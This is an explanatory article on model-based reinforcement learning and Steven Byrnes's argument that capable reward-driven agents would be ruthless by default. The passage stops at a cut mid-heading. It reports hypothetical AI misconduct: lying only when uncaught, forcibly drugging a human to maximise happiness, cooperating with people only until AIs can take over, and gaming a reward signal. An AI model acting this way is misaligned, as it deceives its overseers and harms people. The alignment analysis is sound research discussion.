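# Reward design and capability in model-based reinforcement learning agents

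## The parts of a model-based reinforcement learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Its designers decide what earns reward and how much. A model-based agent also learns a model that predicts how its surroundings respond to its actions. It tries out possible actions in the model and carries out those predicted to earn the most reward. DeepMind's MuZero (2019) mastered board games and video games this way, and engineers now use other model-based agents to control robots and drones.

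Several well-known researchers expect the design to lead to machines that surpass people at nearly everything. Whether such a machine cared what happened to people would then matter a great deal. Steven Byrnes, who has worked on this question full-time for years, argues in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that with the rewards proposed so far, it would not care and would cooperate only while doing so benefited it. His argument depends on how the parts of such an agent fit together.

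### States, actions and rewards

At each step in reinforcement learning, the agent takes an action from its current state, which is the condition of the agent and its surroundings at that moment. The action is followed by a new state, and the reward function, a rule that the designers write or train, gives the agent a number for what just happened. Mathematicians call this a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

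Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*, compares the procedure with operant conditioning in psychology, where behavior that brings a reward becomes more frequent. The comparison covers trial and error but not planning, which lets an agent reject an action it has never tried.

The agent maximizes the return, which is the sum of its current and future rewards, with later ones counted for less: $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where $r_0$ is the reward now and $r_1$ is the reward one step later. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future consequences count. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 3.5 to the return; at 0.99, it adds about 9. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. *TD-MPC2* (2023), which presents an agent that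 several 2026 papers build on, states the standard aim of finding the policy with the highest expected return. The return is averaged over possible outcomes because the same action can turn out in more than one way.

### Once round the loop

In a robot with a camera, for example, an encoder turns the image into a latent state, a short list of numbers that represents the scene. The world model takes a latent state and a possible action and predicts the next latent state. The robot can feed that prediction back into the model with another action, and so simulate a sequence of steps before it moves. A reward predictor, usually built into the world model, takes the same inputs and predicts the reward. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026), a paper on robot control, uses these parts, and *Amortized Low-Rank Adaptation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats much the same list as the common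 pattern.

The reward function is the designers' rule for scoring what actually happened. The reward predictor, which is easily confused with it, is a learned part of the agent that estimates that score in advance.

The value function, or critic, takes a latent state, and in some designs an action, and returns a single number that estimates the discounted reward from that point on. The planner starts from the current latent state, runs candidate action sequences through the world model, scores each one with the reward predictor and the critic, and returns an action to carry out. Many agents also have an actor, a learned policy that maps a state directly to an action and can supply the planner with decent candidates. Agents with both an actor and a critic are called "actor-critic" agents.

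After the robot acts, the camera provides a new picture and the reward function outputs a number. The training procedure compares both with the agent's predictions. It adjusts the world model's prediction toward the state that followed and the reward predictor's toward the reward received. It also adjusts the critic's estimate toward that reward plus the critic's discounted estimate for the new state. The robot then plans again from the new state.

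Byrnes stresses that a planner relies on the critic to evaluate a new plan, and that the real reward can correct the critic only after the plan has run, so an agent's goals can depart from its reward.

Agents differ in when they use the world model to imagine trajectories. *DiffDreamer* (2026), a paper on agile drone flight, describes how DreamerV3, a widely used agent, trains its actor and critic entirely on imagined trajectories. The actor learns to maximize the return along these trajectories, and the critic learns to predict it. When the agent acts, the actor can choose an action immediately, without search.

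Model-based agents also differ in what information their world models learn to keep. DreamerV3 trains its world model to reconstruct the original observation, so the encoding has to preserve a pedestrian in the image whether or not pedestrians affect the reward. TD-MPC2 and its predecessor train theirs for control, without reconstruction, so the encoding may lose details that are relevant to neither reward nor value. An agent's knowledge can therefore depend on what it is rewarded for.

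### The planning rule

An agent that plans at the moment of decision chooses the actions that maximize predicted reward over a fixed number of steps plus the critic's value of the state where those steps end:

$$\underset{a_t,\dots,a_{t+H-1}}{\arg\max}\;\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{i}\,\hat{r}(z_{t+i},a_{t+i})\;+\;\gamma^{H}\,V(z_{t+H})\right]$$

- $t$ is the present step, and $H$, the horizon, is the number of steps that the planner imagines.
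- $a_t,\dots,a_{t+H-1}$ is a candidate sequence of actions, one for each imagined step, and $i$ counts the steps from 0.
- $z_{t+i}$ is the latent state $i$ steps from now; $z_t$ comes from the encoder and the rest from the world model.
- $\hat{r}$ is the predicted reward for taking an action in a state.
- $\gamma$ is the discount factor.
- $V$ is the critic, so $V(z_{t+H})$ is its estimate of everything that follows the last imagined step.
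- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the ways things might turn out, and $\arg\max$ picks the sequence that makes the bracket largest.

Usually the agent carries out only the first action, observes again, and repeats the calculation. Engineers call this receding-horizon control or model predictive control. *Inference Time Policy Optimization for Offline RL with Differentiable World Models* (2026) uses the same sum with a quite different world model based on diffusion, the technique behind many image generators.

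The last term is there because imagined steps take computing time and their errors accumulate, so $H$ has to stay small. Hatch and Boots (2021), in *The Value of Planning for Infinite-Horizon Model Predictive Control*, point out that too short a horizon leads to myopic decisions, and that an accurate value function lets the planner act as though its horizon were infinite. This benefit depends on the function's accuracy, and they warn that an accurate one can be hard to learn for robots with reinforcement learning. They build theirs from the working data of a conventional route planner instead.

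### A robot with a parcel

A robot receives a reward of 10 for delivering a parcel and −1 for every step it takes. The direct route takes 2 steps but knocks someone over, while a detour takes 5 steps and touches nobody. With no discounting ($\gamma = 1$), the return is 10 − 2 = 8 for the direct route and 10 − 5 = 5 for the detour, so the robot takes the direct route.

Suppose the planner looks only two steps ahead. The direct route fits within that horizon and scores 8. After two steps of the detour, the robot has a total reward of −2 and has not yet made the delivery. The critic values the remaining three steps and the delivery at 7, which brings the detour's score to 5. Without the critic, the detour would score −2, the same as standing still.

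The world model may predict the fall perfectly well. The prediction is simply worth nothing, because no term in the sum depends on it. Now the designers add a penalty of 20 for a collision. The direct route drops to −12, the detour stays at 5, and the robot goes round. It knows nothing new about streets or pedestrians or what happens to a person whom a robot hits. (In an agent that has to learn its reward predictor and critic, those two would need retraining before the new penalty showed up in its plans.)

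The robot goes round if the penalty is above 3, but with a penalty of 2 it would still go straight through, for a total of 6.

### How a language model differs

Large language models, such as those behind chatbots, instead get most of their training from predicting what comes next in human text. Byrnes describes this as turning observations directly into behavior. When the training text has an "a" at some point, the model becomes more likely to output an "a" there, without any reward or desire to imitate being involved.

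Watching a person do something improves a model-based agent's world model, but whether the agent then does the same depends on how that action scores. So a chatbot can pick up ordinary decency from the human writing it was trained on, while the parcel robot has no such source. Byrnes accepts, with caveats, that the apparent niceness of chatbots is some evidence about chatbots, but he refuses to apply that evidence to model-based agents. He repeats the point in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, a revision of his book-length series, where he calls the two "profoundly different algorithm classes".

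That fairly describes the pure types, but real systems increasingly mix them. Developers also train language models with reinforcement learning. Byrnes granted in April 2025 that a small but growing part of the models' ability came from it, and that ruthless behavior was growing too. In the other direction, *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds* (2026) starts with a model trained on images and text and adds a world model and a critic. The critic trains first, on real experience, while the rest stays fixed, because a bad early value estimate would spoil the planning. The agent then alternates between improving its policy in imagination and collecting fresh experience in the real environment. Because such an agent is trained with both human data and a reward, arguments about the parcel robot apply to it only partly.

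### Who is building such agents

Three new companies are pursuing learning from experience, world models, or both. David Silver, who had a central role in AlphaGo and MuZero, left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, he considers language models limited by the human knowledge they are built on. Kahn reports that the company raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation in April 2026, in Europe's largest seed round, and that by September it had added six "cofounders", four of whom were Silver's former colleagues at DeepMind. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that Google Cloud provides the infrastructure, with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips.

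In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin, two of Ineffable's investors, describe the product as a "superlearner" that learns only from the consequences of its own actions, without pre-training or imitation. If the company holds to that, the product will lack the imitation that Byrnes credits for chatbots' good behavior.

Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, launched Oak Lab in July 2026 with his former student Khurram Javed. Both came from John Carmack's company Keen Technologies. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* quotes their long-term goal of building a trillion-parameter agent that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts. Sutton had already sketched a design in Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), where he describes a model-based reinforcement learning architecture in which every component learns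 continually. Its value function would keep changing while the agent ran, so a check of that function might not hold a few months later. Sutton is less dismissive of language models than Silver's investors are, and in Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* he puts them at roughly a quarter of intelligence.

Yann LeCun's AMI Labs fits the description more loosely, because his declared aim is to build a world model and reinforcement learning is less prominent in that plan. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 after about twelve years as its chief AI scientist. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that his new company has $1.03 billion behind it, and that preprints from his circle in late May found current world models still brittle. Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) recounts that he called language models a dead end in July. Even so, Byrnes raised the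 same objection to LeCun's earlier blueprint for an autonomous machine that he later made to a reward proposal by Silver and Sutton.

All this money is evidence of what investors expect, but the published agents have much more modest abilities. TD-MPC2 is known for its work on continuous control tasks, and *DiffDreamer* is about flying a quadrotor.

### Three questions about separability

The parcel robot example makes separability seem obvious. Separability is the idea that designers can build an agent's capability without deciding what to reward it for, and can choose the reward without rebuilding the capability. People who debate this idea tend to conflate three questions.

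Can an agent be highly capable with no prosocial motivation? Capability here means how well an agent achieves whatever objective it has, across many environments. Prosocial motivation means wanting others to fare well, or wanting to follow norms, for its own sake. The robot that takes the detour has not shown prosocial motivation. It goes round because the penalty for a collision is 20, and cooperation that lasts only while it serves another goal is merely instrumental. But a toy example with two routes cannot show that an agent that has to learn everything it knows can also be capable without prosocial motivation. Byrnes points out that if MuZero's reward is fixed at zero, it will produce random moves forever, and "it won't start fighting for justice". That is true, but it won't learn to play chess either. An agent needs some reward to develop skill, and how much the choice of reward shapes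 that skill is an open question.

Byrnes thinks that writing a reward that produces care is a technical problem of its own. He calls it the technical alignment problem, which is to find the code and training that would make an agent want what people have decided it should want. He pictures a slot in the source code where programmers can put any reward function they like. The collision penalty took one line, but only because somebody had already thought of that harm and had a way to detect it. A person could accept that callous agents are possible and still believe that good rewards will be easy to write, or that developers will find them in the course of ordinary engineering.

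Byrnes uses human beings as evidence in two ways. Most people are both competent and, to some degree, kind, which he takes as a sign that some reward function can produce the combination. He also treats people with psychopathy, a personality pattern marked by callousness, shallow emotion and antisocial conduct, as a rough picture of an agent whose reward lacks the human social drives. Both comparisons assume that the brain works enough like the agent described here, and Byrnes himself says that it runs a "yet-to-be-invented variation" on model-based reinforcement learning. If that assumption is false, the human evidence no longer applies, and the argument from the agent's parts would have to be judged on its own.

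## The argument that a capable agent can lack concern for others

The parcel robot could predict that it would knock someone over and still take the direct route, because nothing in its sum depended on the fall. Byrnes and other pessimists think that a far more capable agent could behave the same way. Their reasoning comes down to four premises:

1. Planning and prediction serve whatever objective the designers supply.
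2. Facts about other people's welfare do not by themselves rank plans.
3. The ranking comes from the reward and from what the agent learns from it.
4. A reward with nothing in it that produces concern can still train full capability.

If all four are true, an agent can be highly capable and care nothing for anyone. This conclusion is weak because it claims only that such an agent is possible. A person could accept it and still think such an agent very unlikely, because developers would not deliberately design one. Byrnes argues for the much stronger conclusion that developers will get such an agent by default, meaning unless somebody invents a technique that prevents it.

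### How the premises work

Whether the agent ranks an unhurt pedestrian above a delivered parcel depends on the reward, not on the world model or the arg max in the planning rule. An experimenter can test this by changing the reward and keeping the same world model, although some world models leave out information that was irrelevant to the old reward.

The premise about welfare is that understanding other people is not enough on its own to make an agent care about them. Byrnes gives an example in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. An onlooker sees a man named Ahmed standing in a queue and learns that Ahmed wants ice cream, that he will get it in a few minutes by queuing, and that nobody minds. None of this makes the onlooker want to join the queue unless he already likes ice cream. Byrnes thinks that knowledge of other people's thoughts and feelings works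 the same way. A hunter has to predict what an animal wants, and a soldier has to predict what his enemy believes, and both use the knowledge to kill. Learning to understand people may still tend to make an agent care about them, but experiments would have to settle that.

In the planning rule, the ranking can come only from the reward predictor and the critic. The critic is a learned estimate, so the agent could acquire concern for others by accident if the critic scored people's welfare highly. An agent that starts out as a language model has one more source for its ranking, the human text it learned from. The premise about ranking therefore does not rule out concern for others, and a designer can look for it in these sources.

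The argument then depends on the claim that a reward that includes no concern for others can still train a fully capable agent. Silver and Sutton support this claim, although Byrnes attacks their proposal. They argue that even one simple reward signal might be enough to produce broad intelligence, because reaching a simple goal in a complicated world can take a wide variety of skills. An agent rewarded for a firm's profit would have to learn to negotiate, hire good people and keep customers happy, and it could learn all of this as a means to profit. But nobody has yet trained a broadly capable agent this way. The evidence comes from games and control tasks, and a critic could argue that an agent without real concern for others would never fully learn some of the skills that matter in human society.

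### Hume, Bostrom and the possibility of a callous genius

David Hume argued in 1739 that reason alone never moves anyone to act. In his view, we use reason to learn what is true and how to achieve our ends, but the ends themselves come from desire. He even claimed that preferring the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger is not contrary to reason. Hume also complained that moral writers move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining how. Byrnes borrows the "is" and "ought" vocabulary, but his argument depends on the claim about motivation. Even if a philosopher derived "do not knock people over" from plain facts, the robot would still need something to make it act on that conclusion.

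In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a related claim about machines, which he called the orthogonality thesis. He argued that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning one that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to achieve goals. "Efficiency" might be a better word, since it doesn't imply wisdom or goodness.

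Like the weak conclusion, the thesis is about what can exist. It would still be true if nearly every intelligent machine people built were kind.

Moral rationalists, of whom Kant is the best known, hold that moral requirements are requirements of reason. On this view, a callous agent makes a mistake in reasoning. Suppose the rationalists are right, and the parcel robot's world model contains a sound proof that knocking people over is wrong. The proof would change the robot's plan only if it affected the output of the reward predictor or the critic. Otherwise, the robot could state the proof and still knock someone over. A modest rationalist, who thinks only that callous agents ignore a reason that applies to them, can accept this.

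A bolder rationalist thinks that anyone who truly recognizes a wrong is at least somewhat motivated to avoid it. She has to reject the premise that facts about welfare do not rank plans. She can reply that the robot only manipulated symbols and never recognized the wrong, or that an agent with such a gap in its understanding could not become highly capable. Philosophers often cite psychopaths here, because some psychopaths seem to know the rules without being moved by them.

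Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that the usual argument for existential risk from AI relies on two different notions of intelligence. The expectation that machines will outdo people at everything assumes general intelligence, which in people includes the ability to step back from a goal and ask whether it is worth having. The orthogonality thesis needs only instrumental intelligence. A machine with general intelligence might reject a terrible goal, but it is less clear why one with only instrumental intelligence would surpass people.

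One answer is to define capability throughout as skill at achieving whatever objective the agent has. An agent could design a virus or corner a market without considering whether it should. It might even be good at reflection, since examining its subgoals and dropping the useless ones would help it achieve its objective. But it has to judge those subgoals by some standard. In a model-based agent, that standard is predicted reward plus the critic's estimate, and the planner would score a plan to adopt kinder goals the same way.

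This answers the charge of equivocation, but it does not settle how a very capable agent's goals would change as it thought about them, because nobody has observed such an agent. The claim that a capable agent can lack concern for others still seems sound, as long as a reward that leaves out such concern can train broad capability.

### Search or imitation

Showing that a capable agent can lack concern for others does not show that it is likely to, and Byrnes acknowledges this. His *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026) is a dialogue with an imaginary optimist about artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than people. The optimist objects that ruthlessness is a very specific and strange thing to expect. Byrnes agrees that most things in the world are not ruthless, so one needs a positive reason to expect ruthlessness from an AI.

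Byrnes reasons that a superintelligence able to found a company and then run and staff it for years, or to invent a new scientific paradigm, could not be picking its actions at random. There must be some explanation of how it finds the right ones, and he claims that only two explanations work in practice.

One explanation for an AI's capability is that it has desires about the future and searches for actions that will fulfill them. Byrnes calls this consequentialism, meaning a way of choosing actions rather than the moral theory of that name. Reinforcement learning and model-based planning are both examples. The other explanation is imitation, where developers train an AI to predict what a skilled person would do in a given situation and the AI then does it.

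An agent that learns by imitating humans picks up their decency along with their skill, but an agent that gains its skill through search does not. Byrnes adds that search tends to corrupt designers' harmless-sounding aims. For example, "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying", and "it's good if the human is happy" becomes an instruction to make the human's happiness as probable as possible, which the agent could do by forcibly drugging the human.

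The word "sociopath" implies more than Byrnes's argument requires. He told Liron, host of the interview show Doom Debates, that it is not a technical term and that he uses it to convey the intuition. By July 2026 he was stressing that a ruthless agent might make mistakes, have inconsistent preferences, or want a jumble of things that its designers never rewarded. It is ruthless because it does not value people's survival as an end in itself.

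He thinks the argument holds despite language models. They may keep getting their ability mainly from imitation, in which case they will never get far beyond what people already know, and some other kind of AI will reach superintelligence through search. Or someone may find a way to push language models far past human knowledge, which would require adding search. He expects the first outcome, but thinks the resulting AI will be ruthless by default in either case.

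#### The sealed box

In the comments under his essay, Byrnes asks readers to imagine millions of language models in a sealed box for thousands of years, with a virtual world to play in and no new data from outside. Humanity was once in roughly that position, and it invented language, science and a $100 trillion economy. He thinks today's language models, as imitators, could do nothing comparable.

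A language model can keep some new knowledge in its context window, the text it can process at one time, but Byrnes doubts that centuries of unfamiliar science would fit there in usable form. One commenter wondered whether smart adults who forgot everything after an hour could still invent things if they had very good notes. Byrnes replied by imagining a series of people from a century before linear algebra, each of whom gets one hour and can send notes to the others. Nobody would have time to absorb the concepts and then add to them, however good the notes were.

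He told Liron, "I think you can choose alignment or capabilities, but not both." The box would need a way to keep changing the models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and a rule for deciding which new ideas to keep. If the models kept whatever seemed right to them, errors would compound. If they kept whatever produced good results, selection would gradually replace the human material they began with, and the decency that came with it.

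#### What "by default" depends on

This argument is in some tension with the first of the four premises. If planning serves whatever objective the designers supply, then search does not inherently make an agent ruthless or kind. A planner whose objective gave heavy weight to the pedestrian's welfare would go to great lengths to protect the pedestrian. Byrnes accepts this and points to people, whom evolution made less ruthless by giving them social instincts.

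The strong conclusion therefore needs the further premise that nobody knows how to write a reward that produces concern for others even when a capable agent pursues it hard. Byrnes believes this, though he also thinks a solution probably exists. "By default" is then a claim about current engineering knowledge, which could change with one good idea. The contrast between search and imitation does not establish that claim.

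A commenter asked how Byrnes could know that there are only two explanations. Another replied that decades of research had produced no third method that works, which is a fair reason to doubt that one exists, but not proof. Someone else pointed out that people also learn a lot from being surprised, which seems to be neither imitation nor the pursuit of an outcome.

The two explanations can also combine. The people a language model imitates search for outcomes, and most of them have a conscience. A good enough imitation of a scientist might search as she does and stop where she would. One commenter thought it more than 50% likely that developers could preserve an AI's good character as it kept learning. Byrnes asked where the training data for the new knowledge would come from, and predicted that the source would in effect be an objective that eventually overrode everything else. The commenter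 proposed mixing in character training at every stage and having the AI check new lessons against its existing values, as people often do. This might work, or it might fail slowly without anyone noticing, and neither side had experimental evidence.

### When cooperation pays

A common objection to Byrnes is that selfish machines would obey the law, as many selfish people do. An agent with no concern for anyone still needs suppliers, customers and a reputation. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* describes mutualism, a stable arrangement in which each side gains from the other and so has a reason to keep cooperating. Some people go further and argue that societies can design laws under which nearly every agent, whatever it wanted, would do better by trading than by stealing.

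Byrnes replies that an agent with a selfish reason to cooperate in 95% of situations will not therefore cooperate in the other 5%. These percentages are an illustration and do not come from any measurement, but a little arithmetic shows what he means. Suppose that an agent can steal something worth 10, and that if someone catches it, it will lose the loot and pay a fine of 100. With a probability $p$ of getting caught, the theft is worth

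$$10(1-p) - 100p.$$

The expected value of theft is −12 at $p = 0.2$, so the agent stays honest, but it rises to +4.5 at $p = 0.05$, so the agent steals. The switch happens at about 9%. A second agent faces the same choice but also subtracts 15 for the victim's loss, whether or not anyone finds out. Even if this agent is certain to get away with the theft, the theft is worth 10 − 15 = −5 to it, so it does not steal. Both agents stay honest at $p = 0.2$, so an observer could not tell them apart there.

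Rewarding good conduct does not obviously make an agent care about others. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien*, Byrnes imagines a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button whenever he notices it following the rules. Byrnes expects the robot to end up with something like a "desire to be noticed following the rules". This robot corresponds to the first agent in the arithmetic above.

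In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) suggest that an agent might have a selfish reason to change its own goals, because it could cooperate and bargain better if others trusted it. Cooperation that began as a means could then become something the agent wanted for its own sake. They are challenging a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, on which an agent's goals stay independent of how intelligent it is. But such an agent would presumably change its goals only as much as needed to satisfy the parties it had to deal with. People who could neither inspect its goals nor offer it anything would have little influence over the result.

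Much therefore depends on the balance of power. According to *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, mutualism often arises between groups that pose no threat to each other. Byrnes expects that AIs will at first benefit from being kind to people, but no longer will once they are numerous and competent enough to run the world without us. He adds that they might still cooperate with one another, through contracts or as copies of the same AI, without any warmth toward people.

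Anyone who makes this objection accepts that the agent lacks concern for others. The objection is about how much harm would follow and how long good institutions could prevent it. They could prevent it for a long time if the agents stay roughly as powerful as people and companies are now.

### Counting possible goals

A simpler argument for the strong conclusion is that, of the vast number of goals an AI might have, only a few include human welfare, so an AI will probably end up with one of the others. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in 2024 that, by the same logic, neural networks should never work on new data. Among all the functions that fit a set of training examples, far more give nonsense on the next example than give the right answer. Yet trained networks usually do well, because training favors some functions over others rather than picking one at random. We can therefore infer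 very little from the number of possible goals unless we also know which goals training favors.

This is a good objection to anyone who draws a prediction directly from the orthogonality thesis. It is weaker against Byrnes, because his argument is about what a particular process tends to produce. The optimist in his argument is the one who brings up "some random mind" and has to explain how anybody would pick one. Human minds and language models come from particular processes, as Byrnes says, and so will reinforcement learning agents.

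But he then has to explain what reinforcement learning favors. If a supervisor's smile triggers the reward, he expects the agent to learn "I want the supervisor to smile" rather than "I want to be nice", because the smile is an easy concept to learn, comes right before the reward and always goes with it. This is plausible, but it is the sort of claim that Belrose and Pope would want tested, since it concerns what training favors, and intuition has a poor record in predicting how neural networks generalize.

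### Language models that seem kind

The most natural objection to Byrnes is that people talk to very capable AI every day, and it is mostly pleasant. Liron, himself a pessimist, told Byrnes in early 2026 that he had once expected a powerful AI to try to optimize the universe even if asked only for a cup of coffee. He had since used the coding agent Claude Code and found that it did the job and waited for the next one. He called this a slight but significant update to his views.

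*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* makes the optimistic case more directly. Current models follow instructions well even in situations far from their training, so later ones might too. Pessimists point out that evolution shaped people to reproduce, yet people invented condoms. The essay's reply is that most people still want children, usually their own, so the goal has generalized fairly far. The author acknowledges that much of this rests on personal experience with current systems.

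Byrnes makes the testable claim that the models' good behavior and ability both come from imitating human text. The main rival source of ability is reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which rewards a model for correct answers to problems that a program can grade, such as mathematics and coding. If much of the models' current ability came from this training, their good behavior would be harder to attribute to imitation.

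#### How much comes from imitation

Later in 2026 Byrnes set out his evidence in *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, where "LLM" means large language model and "RL" means reinforcement learning. A model that learns by imitation gets a correction for every word or fragment of a word, while one that learns from graded problems may write thousands of words and receive feedback only on whether the answer was right. Byrnes estimates that even if training on graded problems used half the computing power, it might supply only 0.01% of the information.

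He also looks at the notes models write to themselves while working on a problem. Imitating human text keeps these notes readable, but the reward for a correct answer doesn't depend on readability, so a model under strong enough pressure from that reward should drift into gibberish. The notes have become odd in places, but people can still mostly read them.

Byrnes cites a 2025 paper by Yue and colleagues, who found that when a model trained with reinforcement learning could solve a problem, the version without that training could generally solve it too, given enough tries, perhaps 1,000. He illustrates this with a hypothetical example in which imitation raises the chance of solving a problem from one in 10¹⁰⁰ to one in 1,000, and reinforcement learning then raises it to 90%. If each doubling of the chance counts as one bit, imitation supplies about 322 bits and reinforcement learning about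 10. He adds that a user would care enormously about those last 10.

Another 2025 paper, by Liu and colleagues, reported contrary evidence. After long reinforcement learning, models could solve problems that the original models failed however often they tried. Byrnes doubts that this shows the models learned something new, because they may only have become more reliable at steps they already knew. If a problem needs 20 correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 10% of the time will succeed once in 10²⁰ attempts, which in practice means never. At 95% per step, it will succeed about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). This is only a possible explanation of the result, and Byrnes says he only skimmed the paper. He also warns that all these experiments used open models that are now out of date.

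*RL in Name Only*, another paper from 2025, gives some support on different grounds. In the usual setup for this training, the state is just the text that the model has written so far. The paper argues that this makes the decision process degenerate, so it hardly needs reinforcement learning methods. Such a model is very different from the parcel robot, which has to learn about a street.

Readers of Byrnes's essay objected in the comments. One accepted the estimate about information but denied that it mattered. The commenter argued that a model's knowledge of which pastry a particular bakery is known for takes up information but has no bearing on safety, while its goals and general way of reasoning might take up very little and affect safety greatly. Byrnes replied that imitation supplies goals too. He said that a model trained only on text will continue "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a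 coat, and that such continuations can become real goal-seeking once the model has tools to act with. He also called the commenter's overall position very reasonable.

Another reader asked why companies would use a fifth or more of their computing power on a method that did so little. Byrnes answered that they badly want the small change it makes and cannot get it more cheaply. He also reworded a heading in the essay. He had written that an hour of reinforcement learning should add far less *capability* than an hour of imitation, and he now writes that it conveys far less *information*. This was a concession, since the critics had argued that a little information can do a lot. Others expected the 2025 experiments to explain less and less as companies did more reinforcement learning.

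Imitation probably accounts for most of the models' knowledge, but it is much less clear whether it also accounts for most of their behavioral tendencies.

#### What the dispute implies for Byrnes

It is unclear whether Byrnes's case is stronger if reinforcement learning has contributed a little or a lot to current models. If it has contributed little, their kindness is no evidence about agents that learn everything from reward. But any ruthlessness they have already picked up would then have come from a small amount of reinforcement learning, which he regards as a bad sign for models that will get more. If it has contributed a lot, the models have stayed mostly pleasant anyway, which counts against the idea that ruthlessness is the default.

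Byrnes thinks recent models are somewhat ruthless some of the time, which fits his account because he would expect this from a great deal of imitation and a little reinforcement learning. He contrasts them with Microsoft's Bing chatbot of 2023, which by one account was trained without reinforcement learning. It misbehaved badly, but with "a very human flavor of craziness", whereas the misbehavior of recent models looks to him more like the relentless pursuit of a score.

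Almost any mixture of good and bad behavior would fit Byrnes's prediction that more reinforcement learning will make models less nice. He says he cannot tell how fast this will happen, and developers are meanwhile training for good character and looking for ways to limit the damage. A fairer test would give copies of one model different amounts of reinforcement learning and no other training, then check whether the copies that got more were more willing to lie and cheat.

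## Changing the reward while keeping the world model

In the toy example, the collision penalty changed the parcel robot's route but not its knowledge of streets. That result was built into the example, but researchers have also tried similar reward swaps on agents they built. The swaps work well in some designs and only roughly in others. In MuZero's design, a new reward may fail unless the world model is also retrained.

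### Reversing the sign of a reward

Byrnes's example in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* is AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. It gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If a programmer swaps the two numbers, the same code gets better and better at losing. One version would become superhuman at Reversi and the other at "Anti-Reversi", which Byrnes calls an entirely different game. The opponent can never flip a disc in the corner, which makes it valuable in Reversi and a burden in Anti-Reversi.

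Byrnes cites no trial of changing the reward while keeping the world model, though it would be surprising if this failed. A milder change to the reward did work. Schmidt, Moran and colleagues (2019) replaced AlphaZero's numerical reward with a ranking of outcomes, so that nobody had to decide how much the margin of victory should count. On a sample game, their program learned optimal play in about the same time as the original AlphaZero.

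The sign reversal shows that the same learning code can serve opposite goals, but it provides less evidence about whether learned knowledge can be reused. AlphaZero's programmers supply its world model, the rules of the game, which stay the same whether the program is rewarded for winning or losing. The program learns a network that judges positions and suggests moves, and that network would have to relearn nearly everything after the reversal. A developer who wanted to add concern for people to a finished agent would hope to keep most of what it had learned. A better test therefore uses an agent that learned about its surroundings under one reward, or under none, and then received another.

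### Counting future visits

In 1993 the neuroscientist Peter Dayan described a way to store predictions that makes the separation exact. His successor representation records, for a given policy, how much time the agent will spend in each state in the future, with later visits counted for less:

$$M^{\pi}(s,s')=\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}\,\Pr(s_t=s'\mid s_0=s,\pi)$$

Here $s$ is the state where the agent starts, $s'$ is a state it might visit, $\pi$ is the policy, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $t$ counts the steps. The value of the policy is then the visits to each state times the reward there, added up:

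$$V^{\pi}(s)=\sum_{s'}M^{\pi}(s,s')\,r(s')$$

*Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2022) points out that this separates how the environment behaves ($M$) from the rewards the agent receives ($r$).

Suppose an agent at A can reach C through B, or by a longer route through D and E. The trip ends at C and the discount factor is 0.9. The visit weights are:

| Route | A | B | C | D | E |
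|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-B-C | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| A-D-E-C | 1 | 0 | 0.729 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

With a reward of 10 at C and nothing elsewhere, the short route is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 and the long one 0.729 × 10 = 7.29, so the agent goes through B. Now the designers put −10 at B. The short route falls to 8.1 − 9 = −0.9, the long one stays at 7.29, and the agent goes round. Every number in the table is the same as before. (Any penalty at B above 0.9 would have been enough.)

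Each row of weights applies to only one policy, though. An agent that had stored only the first row could work out that its usual route was now worth −0.9, but it could not compare that with the value of any other route. To respond well to any new reward, it would need a row for every policy that some reward might make the best one.

A robot with a camera cannot keep a separate prediction of future visits for every possible image. With successor features, the agent instead predicts the discounted total of each feature in a fixed list. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, explains that the agent can then evaluate a policy on a new task just by changing the weight on each feature. This works only if the new reward is a weighted sum of those features.

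That condition can fail even when the features contain all the information the agent needs. Touati and colleagues give the example of a maze in which the features are the agent's exact coordinates, $x$ and $y$. A weighted sum of $x$ and $y$ can express a reward such as "the further east, the better", but not "go to that spot in the middle", so the agent cannot solve the second task. On a ring, by contrast, two features (the sine and cosine of the angle) are enough to send the agent to any place, however many places there are.

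### Exploring first and getting a task later

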